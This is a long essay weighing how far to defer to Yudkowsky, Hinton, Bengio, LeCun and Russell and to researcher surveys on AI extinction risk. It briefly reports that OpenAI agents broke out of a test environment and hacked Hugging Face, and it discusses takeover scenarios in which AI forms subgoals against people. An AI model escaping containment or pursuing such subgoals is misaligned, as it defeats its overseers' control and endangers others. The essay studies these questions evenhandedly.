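The oldest example dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty. He expected nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, to arrive "no later than 2010" and to destroy humanity by default. As Garfinkel understands it, the Singularity Institute planned to build a superintelligence before that happened. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his small team could do so between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began designing a new programming language for this, Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would include ideas no other language had. Garfinkel knows of no promising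 later work that builds on this period, though he says he has only skimmed some of it.

Garfinkel defends judging Yudkowsky, in his forties, by a forecast he made at twenty, because the old belief was so similar to the current one. Both times, Yudkowsky was nearly sure that a new technology would soon kill everyone, had thought hard about the subject and had organised his working life around it. Holding such an early forecast against him may seem unfair, but the similarity is a fair answer to that objection and makes this the strongest item on the list.

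A less clear example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a few deep insights and very little computing power building "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that would improve its own code until it overtook the world. His reasons included the size of the human genome, which fits into less than a gigabyte, and the seemingly modest difference in brain design between people and chimpanzees. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both have since been central to progress in AI.

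Garfinkel therefore thinks that Hanson's side has held up better, although Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to teach computers common sense by writing out the facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky claims that his own views have held up better than Hanson's, but he was plainly wrong about the need for computing power. His claim about suddenness concerned a stage that AI hadn't reached in 2022, so Garfinkel's statement that it would very likely prove wrong was also a forecast.

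Garfinkel also overstates one detail. He says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred billion billion, in little more than a week. But a footnote quotes Yudkowsky as saying this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process, once the AI has nanotechnology. Even with that condition, the prediction is extraordinary.

Two more examples concern Yudkowsky's arguments. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on reasoning that mostly assumed a sudden takeoff. A few years later he relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that any agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. Critics such as the safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that almost any behaviour fits that description, so the theorem is little help in predicting what an AI will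 do. Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken account of this mixed record. Yudkowsky did disown his writing from before 2003, but mainly because he had underrated the difficulty of making AI safe.

Garfinkel concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on AI risk. He estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

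Garfinkel's examples don't fully support that conclusion, because it compares Yudkowsky with other researchers and Garfinkel doesn't examine their records, or his own, in the same way. The examples do show that Yudkowsky can be nearly certain of something dramatic and be wrong, which is reason enough not to adopt a figure close to 100% from him.

He conceded much of this after the discussion. He had called the examples cherry-picked from the start, and he now explained that they were the ones that came to mind after reading many old papers and mailing lists. He agreed it was fair to call the post's central thesis under-supported, and said he might drop the example about coherence arguments. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The editors of Future Matters broadly agreed with him and suspected that a more systematic review would support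 him, but found some objections to his method plausible.

### Ideas to examine or probabilities to adopt

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, wrote the most substantial reply in the comments under Garfinkel's post. He thought Yudkowsky was one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will get things wrong, and that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and that it matters much less for that purpose whether Yudkowsky's probabilities are too high.

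This is a good answer to part of Garfinkel's case. A person who makes ten bold suggestions, two of them important and eight wrong, has done more for a new field than someone who makes none. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who published a long response to *AGI Ruin*, could use Yudkowsky's ideas without accepting his probability of catastrophe. Future Matters reports that Christiano shared much of Yudkowsky's picture, including the possibility that catastrophically dangerous AI could arrive soon and without warning. But he thought Yudkowsky was too sure of many claims, and too quick to go from doubting that a problem could be solved easily to doubting that it could be solved at all.

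Ngo also made the weaker argument that the effective altruism community's strong move towards Yudkowsky's position over a decade was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel answered with a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky wrote all the same things but never published them, and a freak magnetic storm put the same ideas into the heads of his would-be readers. Yudkowsky would then have influenced no one, but his beliefs would be exactly as reliable as they are now, so his influence can't be what makes him reliable. The community's change of mind is evidence only to the extent that its members, unlike Bob the disciple, checked the ideas for themselves.

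Garfinkel added reasons to be wary of pioneers. They may grow attached to their theory, and they have had less chance than the people they converted to show that they can change their minds. Being early can itself be a bad sign. If the evidence for a danger builds up slowly over thirty years, the first person to announce the danger will often be whoever needs the least evidence to be convinced, and that person will also announce dangers that never come. In one of Garfinkel's comparisons, the first scientist to take the laboratory origin of covid seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it happened.

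Shah, who joined the discussion, objected that people who have to make decisions need the probabilities. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If the chance is that high, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity helps in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the chance is below 50%, it helps in more than half. A donor choosing between pandemic prevention and reducing AI risk would therefore get very different advice depending on whose number they used.

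A few weeks later, Ngo (2022) proposed an alternative in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. He argues that people who defer should combine other people's advice rather than their probabilities, because averaging probabilities question by question can produce nonsense. In his example, one adviser thinks you will probably get into MIT but regret going, and another thinks you will probably be rejected but would love it there. If the first adviser's probabilities of your getting in and of your being happy there are 90% and 10%, and the second's are 10% and 90%, each gives you a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. Averaging their answers to each question first gives 50% for both, and so a 25% chance of getting in and being happy, which neither adviser would accept. Both would have advised you not to put too much effort into the application.

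Ngo would instead treat each worldview as a delegate in a parliament, or give it a share of the budget to spend on what it considers most important. He gave Yudkowsky's worldview perhaps 15 or 20% credence. Under this scheme it hardly matters whether Yudkowsky is 90% or 45% sure of something, since his advice would usually be the same. Shah accepted that the model was reasonable but pointed out that someone still has to choose the shares, and that cutting a share from 50% to 30% redirects a fifth of the budget. Ngo admitted that the quality of someone's advice is harder to measure than the accuracy of their predictions.

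In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who did mathematical research of the kind Yudkowsky recommended, calls him the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI. But he thinks that deferring to Yudkowsky led people to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. He wishes that when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he had said it was mainly because Yudkowsky did. He proposes that people say openly when they are deferring, so that listeners don't mistake one man's opinion for a consensus.

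In the comments, Wei Dai, who had taken part in these debates since the early years, doubted that Yudkowsky deserved such praise. Among Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes, Dai listed hoping that a small team could win the race to build AI while also making it safe, and failing to see that announcing such a plan would inspire others to race. Dai thought these were obvious errors even at the time. If he is right, Ngo's proposal has a problem, because Yudkowsky's choice of direction misled his followers in this case, and discounting his probabilities wouldn't have protected them.

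### When to trust one's own judgement

The quarrel over Yudkowsky is part of a wider dispute about epistemic modesty, the view that people should give their own opinion no special weight and mostly adopt the consensus of others who are at least as well placed to know. Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, defended a strong version of it in 2017. If two doctors with equally good records look at the same scan and only one sees a tumour, an outsider would be unsure which was right. On this view, the doctor who sees it should be unsure too, because her opinion is no more likely to be true just because it is hers.

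Lewis applies this to virtually all beliefs. Ngo points out that many other people's judgement looks as good as one's own, so on this view one should almost never make an important decision based on one's own opinion. Lewis accepts that consequence, but Ngo thinks most people find it hard to believe. Ngo also worries about a community in which everyone defers to opinions that others formed by deferring.

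Yudkowsky's argument against modesty is about incentives. *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book, contrasts modesty with the view that a person can sometimes see that a whole system is failing. It uses the stock market as its standard of comparison. Amateurs can't predict Microsoft's share price because professionals would make a fortune from any mistake they found in it. But nobody at the European Central Bank earns a huge bonus when Europe's economy does better, so Yudkowsky sees no general reason to think an outsider could never spot the bank's errors.

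He applies the same test to academic research. A second critic in *Hero Licensing*, Maude Stevens, reasons that if AI alignment were important, the people who hand out research grants would be funding it. Yudkowsky asks where they published papers examining the question and deciding against it. His reply is strong because grant-makers who never looked into the danger had reached no judgment to defer to. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, disagrees with him on other matters but calls his insights about failing bureaucracies "gold".

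Even if a profession has neglected a subject, a particular outsider may still be wrong about it. Pat brings up the amateur who predicts runaway inflation and feels free to ignore economists, believing they are all idiots. Yudkowsky answers that telling such a person to respect academics doesn't help, since some fields deserve more respect than others, and that the solution is to learn economics. This is sound advice for an amateur with time to spare, but a legislator can't learn every field that bears on human extinction.

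Yudkowsky's account of modesty as a way of policing status also makes it too easy to explain away valid criticism. Some people surely do dismiss him because he never went to university, but he could attribute the same motive to a critic who had read everything he wrote and found a mistake in it.

In the dialogue, Pat also breaks the story's success down into four requirements, gives them probabilities of 80%, 50%, 25% and 50%, and multiplies them to get 5%. Yudkowsky calls this a rhetorical trick, because the steps aren't independent and a project can succeed by another route. His warning also applies to the five-step chain from capability to human response.

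He is right about the danger, but his evidence also weakens his own case. He cites research on car mechanics, who gave "electrical system failures" a higher total probability when they rated a dead battery, a faulty alternator and bad spark plugs separately. People who read a long list of separate ways AI might kill everyone, such as *AGI Ruin*, could overestimate the total probability for the same reason.

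Modesty would have been a bad guide to which questions to study. A modest student in 2005 would have noticed that few AI researchers were worried and chosen another subject. If everyone had been that modest, nobody would have developed the arguments that later persuaded Karnofsky. But a few immodest people are enough to explore a neglected idea, and even they don't have to be nearly certain it's true.

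### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title suggests how sure they are, but their claim is conditional: if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. A reader could accept that and still think extinction is unlikely, because they expect governments to step in or think the technology is further away than it seems.

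To justify such confidence, the authors distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. It is hard to predict where each molecule in a glass of hot water will go, but easy to predict that an ice cube in the glass will melt. Similarly, they argue, nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, only that it would. Melting is easy to predict because people have watched ice melt countless times and physicists understand why it does. The comparison assumes that humanity's defeat is also easy to predict, which sceptics dispute when they doubt that a superintelligence would want to harm anyone or that people would lose control of it.

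The book won recommendations from well-known people outside the field, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry. Their praise suggests that intelligent readers found the argument clear and alarming, but it adds little to the authors' standing on AI because neither man is an expert on the subject. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has followed Yudkowsky's work for many years, was broadly sympathetic but disliked the book's fictional account of an AI takeover, which depends on a sudden jump in ability. In The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker rejected both the argument and the authors' authority.

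The more telling criticism came from people who also take the danger seriously. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had hoped to see how Yudkowsky and Soares had revised their views in light of modern machine learning and objections to their older arguments, and was disappointed. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, complained that their case still relied on a very rapid takeoff that they did little to defend. Garfinkel had said much the same about Yudkowsky's arguments from the early 2010s. Yudkowsky and Soares do answer many objections in a long online supplement to the book. But MacAskill and Collier come from communities that learned much of what they know about AI risk from Yudkowsky, so their objections are hard to attribute to his lack of a hero license.

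## Eminent scientists speaking beyond their own results

Geoffrey Hinton has the credentials that Yudkowsky lacks. He earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence in 1978 and helped popularise backpropagation, the procedure neural networks use to learn from their errors. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He resigned from Google in May 2023 and warned that AI might figure out how to kill people. Critics couldn't dismiss him as an amateur, especially after he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

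In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported "overall skepticism" about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and attributed the radical views on the subject to "futurists and science-fiction authors". Yampolskiy, who surveyed the sceptics with Ambartsoumean in 2023, quotes the panel in a survey of his own. He also lists names that critics have called safety researchers, including "alchemists" and "AI weenies".

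Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had been warning the public since at least 2014, but few researchers of his rank had joined him. Bengio joined him in the same month as Hinton, with an essay on "rogue AIs" that could endanger the human species. He is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that about thirty governments support. As chair he has to summarise what other specialists think, but they don't necessarily endorse his own opinion.

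*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 essay, notes that before pioneers such as Hinton voiced concern, a common complaint about the AI safety community was that few experts in modern machine learning agreed with it. A friend of the author had never found the community's arguments convincing but was persuaded when he heard Hinton. The author wondered whether the friend should have changed his mind.

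### From building the methods to foreseeing their effects

The friend probably reasoned that these scientists built the methods behind modern AI, so they understand how it works and can therefore foresee what it will do to the world.

Hinton co-wrote the 2012 paper that set off the current boom in neural networks. Bengio introduced the attention mechanism to machine translation, and all of today's language models now use it. Russell's reputation rests on nearly fifty years of work across AI, including its safety, rather than on neural networks in particular. But the essay's author could find only one major paper by Hinton, Bengio or LeCun from the previous five years, and thought they knew less about the newest models than the people building them.

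It is less clear how well the pioneers understand their methods. Hinton backed neural networks because they resembled the brain. The essay argues that networks probably succeed because they learn rich mathematical representations, and so gives the pioneers only part of the credit. A reader replied that the pioneers copied the brain because it is so capable, and ended up with capable machines. That is a reasonable answer, since people can choose the right approach for a partly right reason. Hinton and the others also persisted through a decade of slow progress, when most of the profession preferred other methods, which is some evidence of good judgement.

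Hinton's alarm began when he was trying to devise a learning procedure that a brain could plausibly use and concluded that backpropagation was going to be better than anything modelled on the brain. His expertise lends more weight to this technical conclusion than to any other part of his warning. The conclusion supports the claim that machines may come to learn better than people do, but it has no bearing on whether governments would notice the danger in time.

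The premise about foresight is the weakest. According to the essay, the pioneers, like nearly everyone else, failed to predict how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023. While warning of mass unemployment, Hinton told Fortune that ten years out, "We have no idea what's going to happen." Yet he puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked that figure in September 2026. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." This can't be right, because Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work, and Nvidia makes its money from chips that train them. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang also called doom predictions "hurtful", but a hurtful prediction can be true. He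 made a better point when he said that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist said it, as reported in DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of the quarrel.

Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The analogy shows how people should behave if the figure is about right, but it isn't evidence for the figure, which can't be checked against past records as a bus company's crash rate can. Still, someone who has no idea what will happen can't sensibly put the risk at zero, and Hinton's number may be best read as making that point. He doesn't always speak so cautiously. In November he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview by Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*.

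### The radiologists

Hinton's critics often cite his statement in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because deep learning would do better within five years or perhaps ten. The dates come from 新浪网's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. The ten-year period ended in November 2026.

By then demand for radiologists had risen by 26%, and nearly all of them used AI every day, according to Dans (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, puts their average salary in the United States at $571,000 in 2025. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 imaging workers,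 but this doesn't count against Hinton, because these are the technologists who perform the scans and he was talking about the doctors who read them.

Hinton's 2016 claim about technology is harder to judge than the conclusion he drew from it about jobs. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) writes that AI systems now find abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation. That is a lot of a radiologist's work, though it doesn't show that a machine does the whole job better. The conclusion about jobs was plainly wrong. If medical schools had deferred to Hinton, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists just as they wanted more. Wu points out that hospitals still need trained people partly because nobody can safely hand over a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

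In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on a conservative news site, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton admits the error. Bolt uses it to argue against AI "doomerism". The error is relevant because Hinton inferred what would happen in the world from what a machine could do, as he does about extinction. He was a leading authority on the machine but knew much less about hospitals. Still, one forecast is a small sample, and critics picked this one because it failed.

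The two cases also differ in a way that helps Hinton, because a hospital has to choose to replace its radiologists, while the AI in the scenario that worries him acts without anyone's permission. Habit, law and caution can all delay a hospital's decision. The AI would still face practical obstacles that a computer scientist might not know about, but slow adoption by customers would not be one of them. The radiology prediction is therefore a good reason to discount Hinton on dates and on how institutions will behave, but a much weaker reason to discount what he says about learning machines.

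### When prize-winners disagree

LeCun, who won the same Turing Award for the same work, told Forlini in October 2026 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). That July, OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed poor design and supervision, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

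LeCun gave more of his reasons in Seoul on 12 October, where he called an AI takeover science fiction, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He expects progress to be gradual across many fields, so that no superhuman system could appear suddenly. He also thinks that with proper standards AI will be safer to develop than jet aircraft. His exception for software is important, though, because an AI would need software skills to break out of a computer system.

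Hinton, like LeCun, describes machines that pursue an assigned goal by means that nobody wanted. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he says that today's systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal people give them, and that along the way they may form subgoals that make them want to get rid of people. LeCun says that the agents in the July incident were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He expects engineers to build better containment, while Hinton fears that they will fail once and get no second chance. Security engineers probably know more than either man about whether containment will work.

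Two of the three laureates are worried, but that majority may be no stronger evidence of serious danger than one worried laureate would be. Suppose each is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is serious as if it isn't, and twice as likely to be unworried if it isn't as if it is. A layperson who thought serious danger 50% likely would then raise that to 67% after hearing from all three, the same as after hearing from one worried laureate alone. Even this assumes that the three formed their opinions independently, but LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs.

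The disagreement among the three is more informative than how many of them take each side. They developed neural networks together, so if knowing how to build them were enough to settle whether AI will kill everyone, they should have reached the same answer. The count also depends on whom one includes. Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner, takes the risk seriously, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell does not. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite two more well-known sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng, who considered the future too uncertain for such worries to be useful.

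Eminent AI scientists disagree about whether to fear extinction from AI. Their eminence shows that neither view is limited to people who don't understand AI, though it doesn't settle which view is right.

### The wrong experts

Hinton, Bengio and Russell know a great deal about AI, but whether it kills everyone depends partly on governments, armies and markets. Critics therefore accuse them of epistemic trespassing. LeCun makes the accusation most bluntly, though about jobs rather than extinction. In 2026, after Dario Amodei predicted heavy job losses, LeCun told people not to listen to "him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic", but to economists (Business Today, 2026). In a post about a day later, LeCun (2026) wrote that he loved Hinton but that Hinton understood even less about labour markets than Amodei did, and he named five economists to read instead.

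The same objection applies when Hinton talks about consciousness. In the interview that DoNews describes, he complains that most people don't understand what consciousness is but are sure AI lacks it. Philosophers have worked on that question for centuries, and a prize for work on neural networks doesn't make Hinton a leading authority on it. The objection doesn't weaken his argument that AI could cause extinction, though, because a machine could pursue a harmful subgoal without feeling anything.

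Yampolskiy makes the same accusation against AI researchers who dismiss the risk. He calls them the "wrong experts" because most AI researchers are not AI safety researchers. An expert on cement, he argues, isn't necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits, although both matter in a building. He criticizes psychologists and web developers who join the debate just as strongly, arguing that cancer patients listen to oncologists and ignore lawyers.

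The objections to Hinton on society and to LeCun on safety rest on the same argument, that being good at building AI adds little weight to a person's opinion on a question that belongs to another field. If the argument is sound against Hinton, it is also sound against LeCun.

Yampolskiy doesn't apply this standard consistently. He cites open letters signed by "thousands of leading practitioners" as evidence of a consensus about the risk, but by his own standard most of the signatories must lack the relevant expertise. Hinton also lacked it in May 2023, when he had only just begun to speak about safety. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further in their joint survey. They sort scepticism "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", and so assume from the start that the sceptics are wrong, but they provide no matching list of mistakes made by people who are worried about the risk.

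His comparison with oncologists also gives the safety field too much credit, because safety researchers have no equivalent of the survival rates that oncologists can draw on. They do run experiments on how current models behave, which gives them an advantage over other computer scientists on questions about goals and control. But people who think AI is harmless seldom make a career of AI safety, so agreement within the field partly reflects who joined it.

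LeCun includes himself among the people to ignore about jobs, but not about extinction. He told Forlini that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity, which is nearly the same complaint Yampolskiy makes about wrong experts. He then said that effective altruists in those labs suffer from "paranoia", which is a judgment for psychologists to make. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he also advised readers not to listen to the heads of AI companies, because they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. LeCun has an interest too, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which stands to gain if people agree with his argument that AI needs an entirely new kind of system.

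Hinton has lately made some room for specialists. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes how he gave the floor at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 to Paul Christiano, who has spent his career on alignment. The 2023 essay probably comes closest to a consistent standard. Under that standard, Pearl, who is worried, and Mitchell, who isn't, would both count for less because their own approaches to AI achieved much less than neural networks did. The pioneers would count for more than most other people, but for less than physicists deserved to when they predicted what an atomic bomb could do. On that view, the friend was right to take Hinton seriously but changed his mind too much on one man's word.

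### Russell in court

In 2026 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had to decide how far an AI scientist's expertise extends. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers called Stuart Russell as an expert on AI safety. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him and called him a "prominent AI doomer" in its motion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same public warning about extinction as Russell in 2023.

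American federal courts admit an expert's opinion if the witness is qualified and the opinion is relevant and reliable. A judge can still exclude it if the risk of unfairly swaying the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, dated 25 March 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to speak about AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it. She let him testify that AI is transformative, that it poses substantial risks without more work on controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to keep developing it anyway.

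Russell's opinion about incentives concerns economics and politics as much as computer science. OpenAI objected that he had little basis for it beyond his own assertion. The judge answered that Russell had long experience in the field, including work on safety policy, and had cited the huge private investment in AI. Her standard was looser than that of Ballantyne, who would ask whether Russell had the relevant evidence and skills from economics and politics.

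The judge excluded Russell's remaining opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. He had supported it with other people's estimates of the probability of extinction. At a hearing that Local News Matters covered, OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell himself a risk of 1 to 3% a year for ten years, or 10 to 26% in total. Musk's lawyers said that Russell was only citing industry leaders' estimates, and confirmed that he didn't adopt them as his own. The judge ruled that an expert can't be a mere "conduit" for what others have said out of court, and that the unsupported numbers might unfairly prejudice the jury.

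Musk's side tried again on 30 April, and Gonzalez Rogers replied, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Russell, who was paid $5,000 an hour, testified in May about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and the race between companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. PBS reported that Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not address AI risk.

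This was one judge's ruling on one witness in a dispute over a charity, and it doesn't settle whether another court would admit testimony about extinction. But she usefully distinguished Russell's qualifications, which she accepted, from probabilities he had only repeated. Jurors who heard those figures from a Berkeley professor could easily have mistaken them for his own findings. Hinton's 10 to 20% is at least his own estimate, but a judge would want to know how he arrived at it.

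## Surveys and signed statements as evidence

The probabilities that Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept from the jury came from a few industry leaders. Advocates can also appeal to the thousands of AI researchers who have answered surveys about extinction or signed open statements. A good survey can establish what AI researchers believe, but whether their belief is evidence of danger depends on how well placed they are to know, which is much harder to measure.

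### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. Its best-known survey went out in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals.

The team randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of a question about extinction. The broadest version was about how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

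Another version asked only about AI causing extinction or disempowerment because people can't control it. The median answer was 10%. It should have been no higher than the median for the broader question, since loss of control is only one of several ways that AI could kill everyone. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, as it did for Yudkowsky's car mechanics. When the question covered only the next hundred years, the median was 5% again.

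Nearly everyone also answered a question about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They had to assume that such AI would exist, which should have raised the probability of the worst outcome, yet the mean for that outcome was only 9%. Having to assign probability to four other outcomes probably lowered the mean. On this question, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. The equivalent shares on the other three questions were 41%, 47% and 51%, with the highest on the question about control.

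Headlines in January 2024 oversimplified a survey when they announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, because the questions also covered disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Grace answered the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, and accepts that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. She thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, since researchers often seem more worried about other things.

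Wording had a far larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The form of the question mattered too. Those asked to name the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The researchers probably had no firm estimates to begin with, since their answers differed by decades depending on the question.

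The extinction answers were steadier, which Grace counts in their favour, but they may have been too steady. The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though AI changed enormously over that period and the expected date for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys. The unchanged median could be well founded, or respondents could be using 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The mean, however, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, the year Hinton and Bengio began warning the public.

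Grace and colleagues found that 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. While 55% attributed other people's fears of future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These opinions are compatible, but campaigners on either side can cite only the ones that support their case.

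The 2023 results are now a historical record. When Grace wrote her answers to critics, the results of the next survey were still "coming soon", and they have since appeared in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". (AI Impacts also describes this survey, run in 2024, as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its own 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents.)

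Opinion on the speed of development may have shifted further since then. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers can want a slowdown without expecting extinction, though. In 2023, the scenario that the largest share of researchers, 86%, considered a substantial or extreme concern was the spread of false information.

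### The people who didn't answer

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% of them answered at least one question. Suppose that 38% of those who answered gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share of everyone contacted who held that view would be about 6% if none of the other 85% agreed, and about 91% if all of them did. The answers alone can't rule out any figure in between.

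Neither extreme is believable, because each would require all 17,000 researchers who didn't respond to hold the same view. A more realistic worry is that concerned researchers were more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely to do so as their colleagues, with response rates of about 24% and 12%, the true share would be 23% instead of 38%. That would be a large error, but nearly a quarter of the profession would still give an outcome as bad as extinction at least a one-in-ten chance.

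Grace argues that the bias was probably small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people wouldn't have known that the survey would ask about it. AI Impacts also paid respondents, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because they disliked the extinction questions. Women were less likely than men to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's estimates.

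Grace's best evidence against the charge that worried activists produced the result comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they had little reason to take part out of concern about it. Their median answer was 5%, the same as the whole group's. But this match also weakens the survey as expert testimony, because it means the 5% can't owe much to years of study.

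She also defends the 15% response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but would have predicted only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. So 15% is respectable for a survey of this kind, although the people who didn't respond may still differ from those who did.

Even with a perfect response rate, a survey of AI researchers would leave out people who never entered the field or who left it. Somebody who thought AI was likely to kill everyone might well choose another career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

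### Whom to ask

A survey's result can depend more on which group is asked than on what its members know. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 how likely an "existential catastrophe" would be if machines could do most human jobs. The average answer was 6% among members of a Greek association of AI researchers, 8% among the hundred most cited authors in AI, 18% at a philosophy conference that Müller had organised, and 24% at two Oxford conferences, which were largely for people who wanted to build human-level AI or worried about its effects.

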